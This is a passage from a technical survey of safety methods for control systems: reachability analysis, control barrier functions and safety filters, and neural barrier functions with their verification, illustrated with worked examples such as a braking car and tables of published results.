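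This treatment ignores probability. A gust that occurs once in a century shrinks the kernel as much as one that occurs every minute, if both lie within the stated bounds.

### The cost of a grid

Both methods do a computation at every point of a grid covering the state space. With 100 points per dimension, a system with two state variables needs 10,000 points, one with three needs a million, and one with six needs 10¹². Storing a single four-byte number for each of those 10¹² points takes 4 terabytes. A model of a quadrotor with 13 state variables would need 10²⁶ points. This exponential growth is known as the curse of dimensionality.

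Refining the grid also takes much more computation, because a finer grid requires shorter time steps to keep the calculation stable. In six dimensions, halving the spacing multiplies the number of cells by 64 and the number of time steps by two, so the work grows 128-fold. Wang and colleagues put the practical limit on standard hardware at about six dimensions. They computed the kernel for a small vehicle on a race track, using five state variables: two position coordinates, heading, speed and turn rate. Their grid had 122, 82, 72, 13 and 17 points in these dimensions, or about 159 million in total, and the value function stopped changing after a horizon of 5 seconds. The computation was feasible only because they used few points for speed and turn rate.

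Some systems don't require the full computation. Bansal and colleagues describe faster methods for linear systems and ways to split a problem into smaller ones when the dynamics separate suitably. But splitting a problem can miss dangers. With three aircraft, for example, each pair may have an escape route, but one aircraft's escape from another may take it into the path of the third.

### Neural approximations and their error bounds

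Bansal and Tomlin (2020), in *DeepReach*, replaced the grid with a neural network that estimates V from a state and a time. They trained it without examples of correct values. They drew random states, calculated how far the network was from satisfying the Hamilton–Jacobi condition there, and adjusted it to reduce that error, called the residual. Training began at the end of the horizon, where V equals l, and worked gradually backwards in time. The network used sine activation functions because both the residual and the safety controller depend on the slope of V. In their tests, three more common activation functions gave errors about ten times as large.

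On the two-aircraft problem, which has three dimensions when described by relative position and heading, the network misclassified 0.43% of the volume after about 16 hours of training. Using the full state of both aircraft doubled the dimensions to six but added only about an hour. A nine-dimensional version with two evaders and one pursuer took 20 hours. It revealed states, missed by checking the aircraft in pairs, from which the pursuer could force the evaders to collide with each other. Bansal and Tomlin attribute the modest growth in training time to the simplicity of these value functions, and they do not expect their method to overcome the curse of dimensionality in general.

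Later work has handled much larger problems. Feng, Sahin and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control*, report accurate value functions on benchmarks with up to 80 dimensions. But the number of dimensions is a poor guide to difficulty. *Neural Backward Reach-Avoid Tubes with MPC Supervision for High-Dimensional Systems* (2026) reports that on a six-dimensional spacecraft docking problem, plain DeepReach recovered only about 11% of the states from which the spacecraft could dock safely. Adding example trajectories from a planning algorithm raised this to 81%.

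An average error, however small, does not make a learned set safe, because the errors may lie exactly where the controller needs V to be right. Bansal and Tomlin acknowledge that prediction errors make theoretical guarantees difficult. Solanki, Vertovec and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Approximate Reachability (CARe)*, obtained a guarantee by bounding the residual everywhere. If the network's error at the final time T is below ε₁ and its residual is below ε₂ at every state and time, then its estimate at time t differs from the true value by at most

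ε = ε₁ + ε₂(T − t).

An engineer can then treat a state as safe up to time T if the estimate is above ε. To establish the two bounds, Solanki and colleagues used a solver that either finds a possible violation or proves that none exists. When it found one, they retrained the network near that point and tried again.

The paper demonstrates this on a system with only two state variables, position and velocity, using a network with 16 neurons. The best bound it certifies is 0.243, which took about 5,500 seconds to check. The function describing the starting set runs from −0.5 at the centre to 0 at the edge, so the bound, though proven, is about half that range, which is very loose for such a small problem. According to the paper, the solver limits how large the network can be.

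Other researchers accept a weaker guarantee in exchange for a larger set. *Contingency-Aware Planning via Certified Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026) tightens the threshold on a learned value until, with a chosen confidence, a state inside the resulting set is safe with at least a chosen probability. The set may still contain some unsafe states. If they are clustered near its edge, a controller that often operates there may encounter them more often than the stated probability suggests.

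Givens, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *ConDR*, changed the training target to a function that is deliberately too low, so that errors would tend to fall on the safe side. With τ seconds remaining, the exact target lies below the true value by at most ετ, where the user chooses the margin ε. In tests with up to 13 dimensions, their networks labelled fewer unsafe states as safe than DeepReach and a later variant did. The trained network only approximates the target, so certifying it requires a bound on the residual at every state, which a finite number of samples can provide only with some probability.

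Another limitation is that the benchmarks in *ConDR* and the two-aircraft test in *DeepReach* cover only one second. The set of states from which the system can be kept safe for one second contains the viability kernel, but unless V has stopped changing by then, it may also contain states from which the system cannot avoid becoming unsafe later.

### The kernel and a hand-designed safe set

An engineer can often find a controlled invariant safe set without computing the kernel. Suppose the car with 5 m/s² of braking never exceeds 20 m/s, and its designer requires it to stay at least four seconds from the wall at its current speed. The safe set is then d − 4v ≥ 0. Under full braking, d − 4v changes at the rate −v + 4·5 = 20 − v, which is never negative at the speeds allowed. This one-line calculation proves that the set is controlled invariant.

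The rule requires more distance than the kernel does, 80 m instead of 40 m at 20 m/s and 40 m instead of 10 m at 10 m/s. Over speeds up to 20 m/s and distances up to 80 m, it excludes 40% of the kernel. This may not matter on an open road, but it would make the car unusable in a car park.

A simple rule can also err by including states from which safety can't be kept. If the designer chose half a second instead of four, the set would include a car 10 m from the wall at 20 m/s, which can't stop in time. Wang and colleagues show the same error on their race track. One standard construction uses only the distance to the track's edge and how fast that distance is changing, and ignores the limits on acceleration. With their settings, a vehicle heading straight for the edge at 1.5 m/s might have to brake at 3 m/s² to stay in the set, but it can brake at only 1 m/s². The resulting set contained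 many states outside the kernel they had computed on the grid.

The viability kernel excludes only the states from which safety can't be kept, but finding it requires solving for the best control at every state. A hand-designed set only has to be checked at its boundary, which can take little computation even when the system has many state variables. For systems with few dimensions and known equations, Wang and colleagues recommend grid methods for the closest approximation to the kernel, and hand-designed sets when computation has to be negligible. For larger systems, they prefer learned functions.

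## Control barrier functions and safety filters

A controller can use a control barrier function to choose between actions by checking how fast each available action would lower h. A barrier certificate cannot be used this way because it applies to a closed loop, in which the control law is already fixed.

### From h′ ≥ 0 to h′ ≥ −α(h)

Peter Wieland and Frank Allgöwer introduced the term "control barrier function" in 2007. According to Ames and colleagues, Wieland and Allgöwer's definition in effect required that some available control make h′ ≥ 0. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2015) explains that this makes every set h ≥ c invariant. The definition is therefore too strict in the same way as a Lyapunov function, which would make the car brake fully whenever it moved.

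In 2014 Ames, Jessy Grizzle and Paulo Tabuada published a less restrictive version. They used a function B that grows without limit as the state approaches the boundary of the safe set, such as B = 1/h, and required B′ ≤ α(1/B) for an increasing function α. With B = 1/h and α(r) = γr, this becomes h′ ≥ −γh³. The margin h may now shrink, but the maximum rate falls as h approaches zero. But B is undefined on or beyond the boundary, so a controller cannot use the condition if an error carries the system outside.

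Xu and colleagues therefore worked with h itself. Ames, Xu and colleagues (2016), in *Control Barrier Function Based Quadratic Programs for Safety Critical Systems*, developed both versions and worked out how they are related. The version that uses h is now the standard one. A function h is a control barrier function if there is a strictly increasing function α, with α(0) = 0, such that

max over u of h′(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x))

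at every state x in a region containing the safe set. The maximum covers only the controls that the machine can actually apply. Most designs use a straight line, α(h) = αh, where the constant α is a rate per second. This is the relaxed certificate condition B′ ≤ λB again, with B = −h and λ = −α, except that the controller now chooses u. Ames and colleagues trace the case α = 1 back to early work on viability theory.

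For a linear α, the proof of safety takes two lines. If the controller always picks a control with h′ ≥ −αh, then

(h·e^(αt))′ = (h′ + αh)·e^(αt) ≥ 0.

The product h·e^(αt) therefore never drops below its starting value h(0), which gives

h(t) ≥ h(0)·e^(−αt).

If h(0) is at least zero, h(t) is too. For other choices of α, Ames and colleagues rely on Nagumo's theorem, since −α(h) is zero on the boundary. They assume that the gradient of h is nonzero there and that the controller is Lipschitz.

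The inequality also helps when noise has pushed the system out of the safe set, making h(0) negative. It then forces h to climb back towards zero at least exponentially, so the system returns to the set. This works only if the available controls can satisfy the inequality outside the set. The braking car has no such controls, because its h never rises.

### The nearest safe action

In many machines the control enters the dynamics linearly, x′ = f(x) + g(x)u. The rate of change of h is then ∇h·f plus (∇h·g)u. With p = ∇h·f + α(h) and q = ∇h·g, the condition on the control becomes

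p + q·u ≥ 0.

With one control, this constraint is an upper or lower limit on u. With two controls, it allows every pair of values on one side of a straight line.

Suppose a nominal controller, which may be a person or a neural network, proposes the control u₀. A safety filter looks for the allowed control closest to it:

minimize |u − u₀|² subject to p + q·u ≥ 0.

This is a quadratic program, a type of optimization problem that a small computer can solve many times a second. With a single constraint and no limits on u, it has a formula. If u₀ meets the constraint, the filter passes it unchanged. Otherwise the closest allowed control lies on the line p + q·u = 0, directly across from u₀, so it has the form u₀ + λq. Substituting this into the equation of the line gives λ = −(p + q·u₀)/|q|², and hence

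u = u₀ − (p + q·u₀)·q/|q|².

Xu and colleagues prove this for u₀ = 0, and the general case follows by measuring u from u₀. They also prove that the result is locally Lipschitz if q is never zero. The filter therefore doesn't introduce the kind of steepness that gave one starting state two trajectories in the earlier counterexample to Nagumo's test.

For example, if a robot sets its own velocity and is 1 m from a long wall, with h equal to the distance and α = 1, it may approach the wall at no more than 1 m/s. If the nominal controller proposes 2 m/s towards the wall and 2 m/s along it, the filter reduces the speed towards the wall to 1 m/s and leaves the speed along it unchanged.

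For the braking car, h = d − v²/(2a) gives p = αh − v and q = v/a, so the condition is

u ≥ a(1 − αh/v).

The input u is still the deceleration, but the driver may now speed up at up to 3 m/s², which makes u negative. At 60 m from the wall, 20 m/s and a = 5 m/s², h is 60 − 40 = 20. With α = 0.5, p is −10 and q is 4. If the driver proposes to keep a constant speed, the formula gives u = 10·4/16 = 2.5, so the filter brakes at 2.5 m/s².

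The same program can also steer the system toward a goal. Xu and colleagues describe adaptive cruise control, in which a car should settle at a set speed but must keep its distance from slower traffic. The program includes a Lyapunov condition for reaching the set speed, with a slack variable that allows violations but penalizes them. The safety condition has no slack, so the car slows down when the two conflict and speeds up again when the road clears. Another group's method from 2014 combined both aims in a single feedback formula, which existed only if the two never conflicted. In an experiment reported by Ames and colleagues, one barrier function kept a small wheeled robot in its lane and another kept it a fixed number of seconds behind a second robot.

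### What α trades

The constant α sets how quickly the car may approach the edge of its safe set, but does not change the set itself. The table shows what the filter permits when the car is 60 m from the wall and moving at 20 m/s. It also shows where the filter starts braking if the driver tries to hold that speed, which is 40 + 20/α metres from the wall.

| α (per second) | Permitted at 60 m and 20 m/s | Braking starts at |
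|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | braking at 2.5 m/s² or more | 80 m |
| 1 | holding the speed, but not speeding up | 60 m |
| 2 | speeding up at up to 5 m/s² | 50 m |
| 10 | speeding up at up to 45 m/s² | 42 m |

With α = 2 the driver is free at this point, because the car cannot exceed 3 m/s² anyway.

A small α makes the filter act early and gently. With α = 0.5, the braking builds up over several seconds and peaks at about 3.7 m/s², which leaves some braking power in reserve. With α = 10, the filter does not intervene until the car is within 42 m of the wall, and the braking then exceeds 4.5 m/s² within a quarter of a second. A large α interferes less with the driver but requires fast brakes and accurate measurements.

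It also relies on a fast computer. Panja (2024) warns in *Survey Paper on Control Barrier Functions* that a filter running at intervals may violate the condition between updates. Suppose the computer updates ten times a second, α is 20, and the car is 41 m from the wall at 20 m/s. Then h is 1, and the filter lets the driver hold that speed. At the next update the car is 39 m from the wall and can no longer stop in time. If α is 10 or less, this cannot happen to a car that holds its speed or brakes, because h falls by at most its current value between updates.

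Ames and colleagues call the filter minimally invasive, which is true only relative to the chosen α. The filter picks the action closest to the driver's among those that α allows, and these may be far fewer than the actions after which the car could still be kept safe. At 60 m and 20 m/s, for example, the driver could hold the speed for another second and still stop in time, but the filter with α = 0.5 forbids it.

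### Is the condition necessary?

Ames and colleagues describe the condition as necessary and sufficient for safety. Their theorem is the converse result described earlier for closed and bounded safe sets, and it assumes that some controller already makes the set forward invariant.

By Nagumo's theorem, h′ is at least zero on the boundary under that controller. Inside the set, h may fall, but because the set is closed and bounded, the rate of fall has an upper limit at each level of h. This limit shrinks to zero or below as h approaches zero. Any increasing α that stays above the limit satisfies the definition.

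The theorem assumes that the set is controlled invariant, which is what an engineer most needs to establish. It shows that the condition excludes no controlled invariant set of this kind, but not how to find one. The car's permitted set, d ≥ 0, is not controlled invariant, so no choice of α works for it. Even for a controlled invariant set, α may have to be very steep near zero, and the filter would then act only at the last moment.

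In *Predicted-Flow Control Barrier Functions for Real-Time Safe Optimal Control*, Safari and Hoagg (2026) still list constructing a valid barrier function as one of the two main obstacles to using the method, and they attribute the difficulty to limits on the controls. Most of the techniques below obtain a controlled invariant set without computing the whole viability kernel.

### When the control does not appear in h′

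Setting h = d, without accounting for stopping distance, leaves the filter nothing to adjust. The rate of change of h is −v, which does not contain u, so the driver's input cannot affect whether the condition −v ≥ −αd holds at a given state. The control appears only in the second derivative, h″ = −v′ = u.

The relative degree of h is the number of times one must differentiate it before the control appears. It is two for h = d and one for h = d − v²/(2a). A relative degree of two is common because most requirements on robots concern position, while motors and brakes change velocity.

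The usual remedy is to apply the barrier condition twice. To keep d from becoming negative, it is enough that h′ ≥ −α₁h, so define a new function that measures how well this holds:

h₂ = h′ + α₁h = α₁d − v.

Its rate of change is u − α₁v, which does contain the control. Requiring h₂′ ≥ −α₂h₂ gives

u ≥ α₁v − α₂(α₁d − v).

A controller that obeys this rule keeps h₂ at or above zero, by the earlier exponential argument. While h₂ is at least zero, h′ ≥ −α₁h holds, so d also stays at or above zero by the same argument. For a higher relative degree, the engineer repeats the step until the control appears.

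If every α is linear, the result is an exponential control barrier function. Ames and colleagues choose its constants with a standard method from linear control theory that sets how quickly each part of the motion decays. High-order control barrier functions also allow nonlinear α.

Ames and colleagues used the exponential version to make a simulated two-legged robot, DURUS, walk on stepping stones. The foot has to be on the stone only at the end of a step, but a barrier function's condition must hold throughout. They therefore kept the swinging foot inside one circle and outside another, chosen so that the region between them met the ground exactly at the stone. Both conditions depend only on the foot's position, so both have relative degree two.

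Unlike the α in the earlier table, α₁ changes the safe set, restricting it to states with d ≥ 0 and v ≤ α₁d. A car inside the original set d ≥ 0 may therefore start outside the new one. Moon, Orosz and Fathy (2026) simulate such a case in *Designing Barrier Functions for Graceful Safety Control*. An object moves towards a wall at 25 m/s and should stay at least 2 m away from it. It starts 4 m from the wall, so its position is acceptable, but with their α₁ of 4.5 its speed there should be at most 9 m/s. An exponential barrier function failed to prevent the collision, even though the simulation put no limit on the object's acceleration. Outside the set v ≤ α₁d, the method guarantees only that the state eventually returns to the set, and the object hit the wall before that happened.

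Moon and colleagues add a second boundary to prevent this. They rescale h so that it is 0 at the desired distance and −1 at the wall, and replace h in the final condition with h/(1 + h). This changes little near h = 0, but as h approaches −1, the fraction tends to minus infinity, so the condition requires increasingly strong acceleration away from the wall. The effect resembles a spring that stiffens without limit as it is compressed, and their proof uses the energy of such a spring, h − ln(1 + h), which is infinite at h = −1. An object that starts between the two boundaries with finite energy therefore cannot reach the wall, whatever its speed.

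In simulation, the new controller avoided the wall when the car started at 25 m/s from 4 m away, and also from 1 m away. Stopping within 1 m from that speed takes more than 300 m/s² of deceleration, about sixty times what the car's brakes provide. The guarantee applies only to machines with unlimited actuators, since no choice of function can keep a system safe if it starts outside the viability kernel. The second boundary is still useful for machines whose actuators are strong compared with their speed.

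### Limited actuators and several constraints

Actuator limits also determine which values of α₁ are usable. At the edge of the set v ≤ α₁d, the rule requires braking of at least α₁v. With α₁ = 1, a car 20 m from the wall at 20 m/s counts as safe, but the rule requires 20 m/s² of braking and the car can manage only 5 m/s². For speeds up to 20 m/s, the brakes are always strong enough only if α₁ is at most 0.25. With α₁ = 0.25, the safe set is d ≥ 4v, which is the hand-designed four-second rule that excluded 40% of the kernel.

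The curved function α₁(h) = √(2ah) does better, because it gives h₂ = √(2ad) − v, and h₂ ≥ 0 describes the car's viability kernel. But the high-order construction needs a differentiable α₁, and the square root is infinitely steep at zero. Choosing this curve also requires knowing the stopping distance, which the engineer was trying to avoid working out.

If no control satisfies both the limits on u and the barrier condition, the quadratic program has no solution and the filter cannot return a safe action. A collision may still be avoidable. For example, with α₁ = 0.5, the rule requires 10 m/s² of braking at 40 m and 20 m/s, although full braking at 5 m/s² would stop the car just in time.

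Several constraints together can cause the same problem even when each can be satisfied alone. A wall ahead may require the car to brake at 2.5 m/s² or more, while a lorry close behind limits braking to 1 m/s². Each obstacle may have a valid barrier function, yet no control satisfies both conditions. Safari and Hoagg therefore define a group of barrier functions as valid when, at every state in the joint safe set, a single control satisfies all their conditions.

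They also describe a way to merge many functions into one, the soft minimum

−(1/ρ)·ln(e^(−ρb₁) + … + e^(−ρbₙ)).

This is smooth, never larger than the smallest of b₁ to bₙ, and smaller than it by at most (ln n)/ρ. With the 49 constraints and ρ = 20 in their example, the difference is less than 0.2. A larger ρ makes the approximation tighter but the corners sharper. The engineer still has to check the merged function against the actuator limits, because merging the constraints doesn't guarantee that a suitable control exists.

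### Backup controllers

Ames and colleagues construct a barrier function from an emergency manoeuvre, such as a driver braking hard or a pilot pulling up. Let ρ(x) now denote the margin at state x, such as the distance to the wall, and let β be a fixed backup controller. The barrier function h(x) is the smallest margin along the trajectory that starts at x and follows β forever.

If h(x) is at least zero, starting the manoeuvre at x keeps the system safe. So does starting it at any later state on the same trajectory, because the smallest margin still to come cannot decrease. The set h ≥ 0 is therefore controlled invariant within the actuator limits, which β respects. Ames and colleagues prove that h is a control barrier function under mild technical conditions.

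For the car, with full braking as β, the smallest distance occurs when the car stops, so h = d − v²/(2a). With comfortable braking at 2 m/s², h is only d − v²/4. This h can never exceed the Hamilton–Jacobi value function, which takes the best result over all controllers rather than the result of one. A vehicle whose only backup is braking will treat a small obstacle as unavoidable even when it could swerve around it.

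At each moment the filter allows any control that keeps h from falling too fast. Its output moves towards β only as the margin shrinks, so the system may never need to perform the backup manoeuvre.

In practice the computer simulates β for only a few seconds. The simulated trajectory must therefore stay safe and end in a small invariant set, as in the planning methods mentioned earlier. Safari and Hoagg call this set the backup set. The filter also needs the gradient of h, so it has to compute how the predicted trajectory would change if the current state were slightly different. Ames and colleagues warn that this takes a lot of computation when there are many state variables.

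### Planning ahead

An ordinary filter uses only the present state. It may let a robot drive at full speed towards a dead end and then brake sharply, even if a slight turn a few seconds earlier would have avoided both the dead end and the hard braking. Safari and Hoagg address this with a predicted-flow control barrier function, which applies the barrier condition to a whole predicted trajectory.

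The FlowBarrier controller keeps a plan of controls for the next four seconds. It monitors the smallest safety margin along the predicted trajectory and checks that the trajectory ends in a backup set. A single quadratic program then chooses the present control and adjusts the plan to reduce the predicted cost, while keeping the predicted trajectory safe and its endpoint in the backup set. Unlike a fixed backup manoeuvre, the plan can change as the robot moves.

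Actuator limits could still leave such a program without a solution. Safari and Hoagg prevent this by letting the controller shorten its look-ahead. If the controller finds no acceptable change to its plan, it can carry out the existing plan, whose end is fixed in the backup set. If it reaches the end of the plan, the robot is inside the backup set, where a known controller takes over. The program therefore always has a solution as long as the controller starts with an acceptable plan.

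They tested the method on a simulated ground robot among 46 round obstacles. The backup set used the braking car's formula with a deceleration of 2 m/s², which gives the robot's margin minus v²/(2·2). Each controller attempted the same 100 journeys.

| Controller | Reached the goal | Got stuck | Violated safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| FlowBarrier | 88 | 12 | 0 |
| Model predictive control | 85 | 15 | 0 |
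| Planner with ordinary barrier filter | 37 | 55 | 8 |
| Planner with backup barrier filter | 44 | 55 | 0 |

The published counts for the backup filter add up to only 99. The eight safety violations happened because the ordinary filter's quadratic program had no solution, so the backup set removed a real danger. It did little to keep the robot moving, since both filters left it stuck in more than half the journeys. *Control Barrier Function based Quadratic Programs Introduce Undesirable Asymptotically Stable Equilibria* (2020) reports that a filter can itself create standstills.

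Model predictive control, which repeatedly solves a full trajectory-planning problem, did almost as well as FlowBarrier, and the difference of three journeys in a hundred is too small to rank them. FlowBarrier had a clearer advantage in speed, with the lowest computation time of the four. Its guarantee assumes an exact model of the robot and its surroundings. The robot also had only four state variables, few enough for a grid method to compute the kernel directly. Safari and Hoagg expect the approach to extend to larger systems because the computation needed for its gradients grows in proportion to the number of state variables. Someone would still have to supply a backup set for each new machine.

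## Barrier functions learned by neural networks

Every construction so far requires an engineer to supply something, such as a formula for the stopping distance, a polynomial of the right degree or a backup set, and for many machines nobody has one. A model of an F-16 with 16 state variables is far too large for a grid, and the sum-of-squares method generally works only if the dynamics and the barrier are polynomials. Researchers therefore train neural networks to serve as barrier functions. A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, and a large enough one can approximate almost any continuous function.

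Speed is another reason to use a neural network. Sorensen, Black and colleagues (2026), in *A Time-to-Collision Barrier Function Approach to Collision Avoidance for Stochastic Systems*, build a barrier from the shortest time in which a pursuer could reach its target. Computing that time exactly requires simulating the pursuit, so they train a small network to estimate it fast enough for a real-time filter.

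Barrier functions are harder to write for robots that rely on cameras. An image consists of hundreds of thousands of numbers, and nobody can write down a formula that turns them into a distance to the nearest obstacle, let alone a stopping margin. A network can learn to do this from examples, but to check the barrier condition, the engineer also needs a model of how the image will change as the robot moves.

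### Where the network sits

A neural network can replace the barrier, the controller or both. If it replaces the barrier, it maps the state x to h(x), and the quadratic program uses that value and its gradient. The safety guarantee then depends on whether the network satisfies the definition of a control barrier function.

If the network is only the nominal controller, the barrier can still be an ordinary formula. The filter's safety proof holds for any action the network proposes, so engineers can retrain the network without redoing the proof.

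In *Learning Safe Multi-Agent Control with Decentralized Neural Barrier Certificates*, Qin, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train a controller and a barrier together for groups of robots, to get a controller that meets the barrier condition by itself. A proof about this closed loop has to cover both networks, and retraining either one invalidates the proof.

### The training loss

Training adjusts the network to reduce a loss, a number that measures how badly it violates the requirements on a set of sample states. In a simplified form, the loss that Qin and colleagues use is the sum of three parts:

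- over safe samples, max(0, γ − h(x)),
- over unsafe samples, max(0, γ + h(x)),
- over samples with h(x) ≥ 0, max(0, γ − h′(x, u) − α(h(x))).

The first part is zero when h is at least γ on every safe sample, and the second is zero when h is at most −γ on every unsafe one. The third part is the barrier condition with a margin, where u is the control the controller would choose at x. Here γ is 0.01.

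The first two parts of the loss alone train a classifier, which may not be a control barrier function. Suppose the safe samples for the braking car are states at least 60 m from the wall with speeds up to 20 m/s, and the unsafe samples are states with d < 0. The function h = d − 20 is at least 40 on the safe samples and below −20 on the unsafe ones, so both parts are zero. But at 20 m from the wall and 20 m/s, h is zero and falls at 20 m/s however hard the car brakes, so the third part of the loss there is 20.01.

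A nearly perfect classifier can fail as well. Take the car's true barrier and add a small ripple:

h = d − v²/(2a) + 0.1·sin(20d).

This function is always within 10 cm of the true value, but its slope in d swings between −1 and 3, whereas the true slope is 1. At some boundary states near 20 m/s, the function falls by about 40 metres per second under full braking, and the filter would require braking at 15 m/s² when the brakes can deliver only 5. The danger is small, since a car with h ≥ 0 is at most 10 cm short of its stopping distance and could hit the wall at no more than 1 m/s if it braked fully at once. But the filter's quadratic program has no solution at those states, and the proof of invariance no longer applies. A learned h can therefore be accurate even when its derivative h′, which the filter also relies on, is not.

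Leaving out the first part of the loss causes a different failure. A network that returns −1 everywhere has an empty safe set, but the other two parts of the loss are zero because no samples have h ≥ 0.

### Training without safe labels

The loss requires someone to label safe samples before training. *How to Train Your Neural Control Barrier Function* (So et al., 2023) explains why this is difficult. If the labels include a doomed state, such as the car at 30 m and 20 m/s, no function can reduce all three parts of the loss to zero, and the network may learn a safe set that is too large. If the labels cover too few states, a valid barrier may exist but with a needlessly small safe set. Choosing exactly the right labels requires computing the viability kernel, which already provides a barrier.

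Their method avoids these labels by learning the barrier of a backup controller, in which h(x) is the smallest margin ρ along the trajectory that starts at x and follows a fixed policy. They simulate the policy for a while from many starting states, recording the smallest margin and the final state of each run. They then train the network to satisfy

h(start) = min{ smallest ρ during the run, h(final state) }.

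Knowing which states the policy can keep safe is unnecessary, because the network works this out from the recorded margins.

The equation also has useless solutions. A network that returns −1,000 everywhere satisfies it if no recorded margin is lower. To rule these out, So and colleagues discount the future, so that present margins affect the target directly. The discounted function may not satisfy the barrier condition, so they gradually reduce the discount to zero during training.

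The resulting safe set can be small if the original policy is poor. Adding a filter based on the learned barrier to the policy, then training again with the filtered policy as the new starting point, can enlarge the set. With an exact barrier, the new policy is at least as safe as the old one. For a point mass that must stay between two walls, the set covered almost the whole viability kernel after two rounds.

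They also tested the method on the F-16 model with 16 state variables and three controls, where safety meant staying within altitude limits. The nominal controller commanded the aircraft to dive into the ground. In the plotted slice of the state space, the learned filter kept the aircraft safe over a much larger region of starting states than alternatives including earlier neural barriers, a hand-designed barrier and a planner.

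Another test, with 12 state variables, simulated two quadcopters that had to stay in communication range and avoid a faster-moving obstacle. Their nominal controller flew them in circles and ignored both requirements. Two rounds of retraining cut the share of sampled starting states that ended in a violation to nearly zero, 90% below that of the next best method. The team then flew two real drones around a walking robot that served as the obstacle. None of these tests proves that the barrier condition holds between the sampled states.

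### Covering the state space with samples

One way to extend a result from samples to all states is to limit how much the condition can change between them. Let q(x) be the largest value of h′(x, u) + α(h(x)) over the available controls. The barrier condition holds at x if q(x) ≥ 0. Suppose q changes by at most L per unit of distance, every state lies within a distance ε of a sample, and q is at least γ at every sample. Then

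q(x) ≥ γ − Lε

at every state, so γ ≥ Lε proves the condition everywhere. Robey and colleagues used a covering argument of this kind in 2020 for barriers learned from expert demonstrations.

The proof is complete if L is a valid bound, but the number of points needed to cover the state space grows exponentially with its dimension, as it does in the grid methods for the viability kernel. Dividing the unit cube into cells of side 0.1 and sampling the centre of each takes 10² = 100 points in two dimensions and 10¹² in twelve. A computer that checks a million points a second needs about 12 days for the larger grid.

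This comparison still understates the work needed in twelve dimensions, because the corners of a grid cell are farther from its centre in higher dimensions. The distance is 0.05·√n in n dimensions, which is 0.07 in two dimensions and 0.17 in twelve. To bring it back to 0.07, the spacing must shrink by a factor of √6, which multiplies the number of points by 6⁶ = 46,656 and increases the same computer's running time to nearly 1,500 years.

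The bound L is also hard to obtain. Since q contains the gradient of h, L depends on how quickly that gradient changes, and in many common networks the gradient jumps. For smooth networks, a bound that combines the worst case of every layer may be far larger than the true value. If the bound is ten times too large, the samples must be ten times closer together.

### Searching for counterexamples

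An SMT (satisfiability modulo theories) solver can check a continuous range of states without sampling it. Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, write the requirement as one formula: at every permitted state, either h is negative or some available control meets the barrier condition, and at every forbidden state, h is negative. The solver searches for a state that violates the formula. If it finds one, the engineer adds that state to the training samples and retrains the network, much as Solanki and colleagues did when certifying value functions. If it proves that no such state exists, the network is a valid barrier.

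This loop concentrates training on states where the network is wrong, but it is not guaranteed to finish. The common solver dReal also works with a numerical tolerance, so a violation it reports may be an artefact of this tolerance. If it reports no violation, that proves there is none.

Larger networks quickly become hard to verify. In *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023) timed the solver dReal on barriers for a standard test system with two state variables. With 32 neurons in one layer, dReal took 1.27 seconds, but with 64 it had not finished after three hours. Another solver, Z3, had not finished after three hours even with 20 neurons.

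### Exact checks of ReLU networks

Zhang and colleagues obtained much better results by using the structure of ReLU networks, in which each hidden neuron outputs the larger of zero and a weighted sum of its inputs. Such a network divides the state space into flat-sided regions. In each region, h = w·x + b for some constants w and b, so the gradient of h is w. By Nagumo's theorem, only regions that the boundary h = 0 passes through matter for invariance. In each of these, the computer searches for a boundary state at which every available control makes h fall.

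The joints between regions need a separate check, because h has no gradient there. In an example from the paper, the safe set is the diamond |x₁| + |x₂| ≤ 1, described by h = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, and the dynamics are

x₁′ = x₁ + u,  x₂′ = −x₁ + 5x₂,

with no limit on u. Along each straight edge, the slope of h in the x₁ direction is 1 or −1, so some control always keeps h from falling. At the top corner, where x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the right-hand edge requires u ≤ −5 and the left-hand edge requires u ≥ 5. No control can do both, and x₂ is rising at a rate of 5 whatever u is.

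The fault affects much more of the diamond than the corner, because from any point in the diamond where x₂ > 0.2, x₂ keeps rising until the state leaves the set. Random sampling of the boundary would almost certainly miss the corner because it is a single point, so Zhang and colleagues also check every group of regions that meet on the boundary. Wherever these regions meet, some control must keep the state within one of them without letting h fall there.

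Their run times on a desktop computer include the following.

| System | State variables | Hidden neurons | Regions | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard test system | 2 | 32 | 20 | 0.27 s |
| Standard test system | 2 | 512 + 512 | 1,150 | 10 min |
| Aircraft avoiding a tree trunk | 3 | 64 + 64 | 6,545 | 3.3 h |
| Spacecraft approaching a satellite | 6 | 32 + 32 + 32 | 207,405 | 3.9 h |
| Larger test system | 8 | 16 | 37 | 35 s |

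The barriers for the first three systems in the table all passed the invariance check. The eight-variable result is less impressive than it looks because its network had only 16 neurons, which left few regions to check. In another test, the team deliberately stopped training after three or five passes through the data, and the method detected both resulting faulty barriers.

The method also avoids rejecting a good barrier because of a bad controller. Zhang and colleagues check only whether some suitable control exists, and a safety filter can then find it. By contrast, dReal rejected a 32-neuron barrier in the aircraft example when it checked the barrier together with one fixed controller. At the state where the check failed, that controller lowered h at a rate of 1.30, although applying no control would have raised h slightly.

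### Faster checks and failed candidates

*Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates* (Ren, Xue and colleagues, 2025) identifies two weaknesses in this method. If n regions meet at a point, the method may have to check 2ⁿ − 1 combinations. The proof also relies on a numerical optimizer to find the true optimum of each nonlinear problem, but in practice the optimizer may return a worse solution and miss a violation.

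Their own method handles closed loops. They prove that checking each region separately is then enough, provided the border between two regions belongs to both. The set is invariant exactly when w·f(x) ≥ 0 at every state on the set's boundary, in each region that contains more than a thin sliver of that boundary. An optimizer first searches each region for a violation, and any violation disproves the barrier. If it finds none in a nonlinear system, dReal tries to prove that none exists.

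The researchers tested 24 trained candidates on four systems with two to six state variables. The method proved 17 valid and 7 invalid. In their comparison, the 2023 method verified the five valid barriers in two dimensions but settled none of the higher-dimensional cases, where it returned "unknown" or ran out of memory. The seven failures show that a trained network can look like a barrier without being one, but they do not give a general error rate for learned barriers, because the researchers chose the systems and networks.

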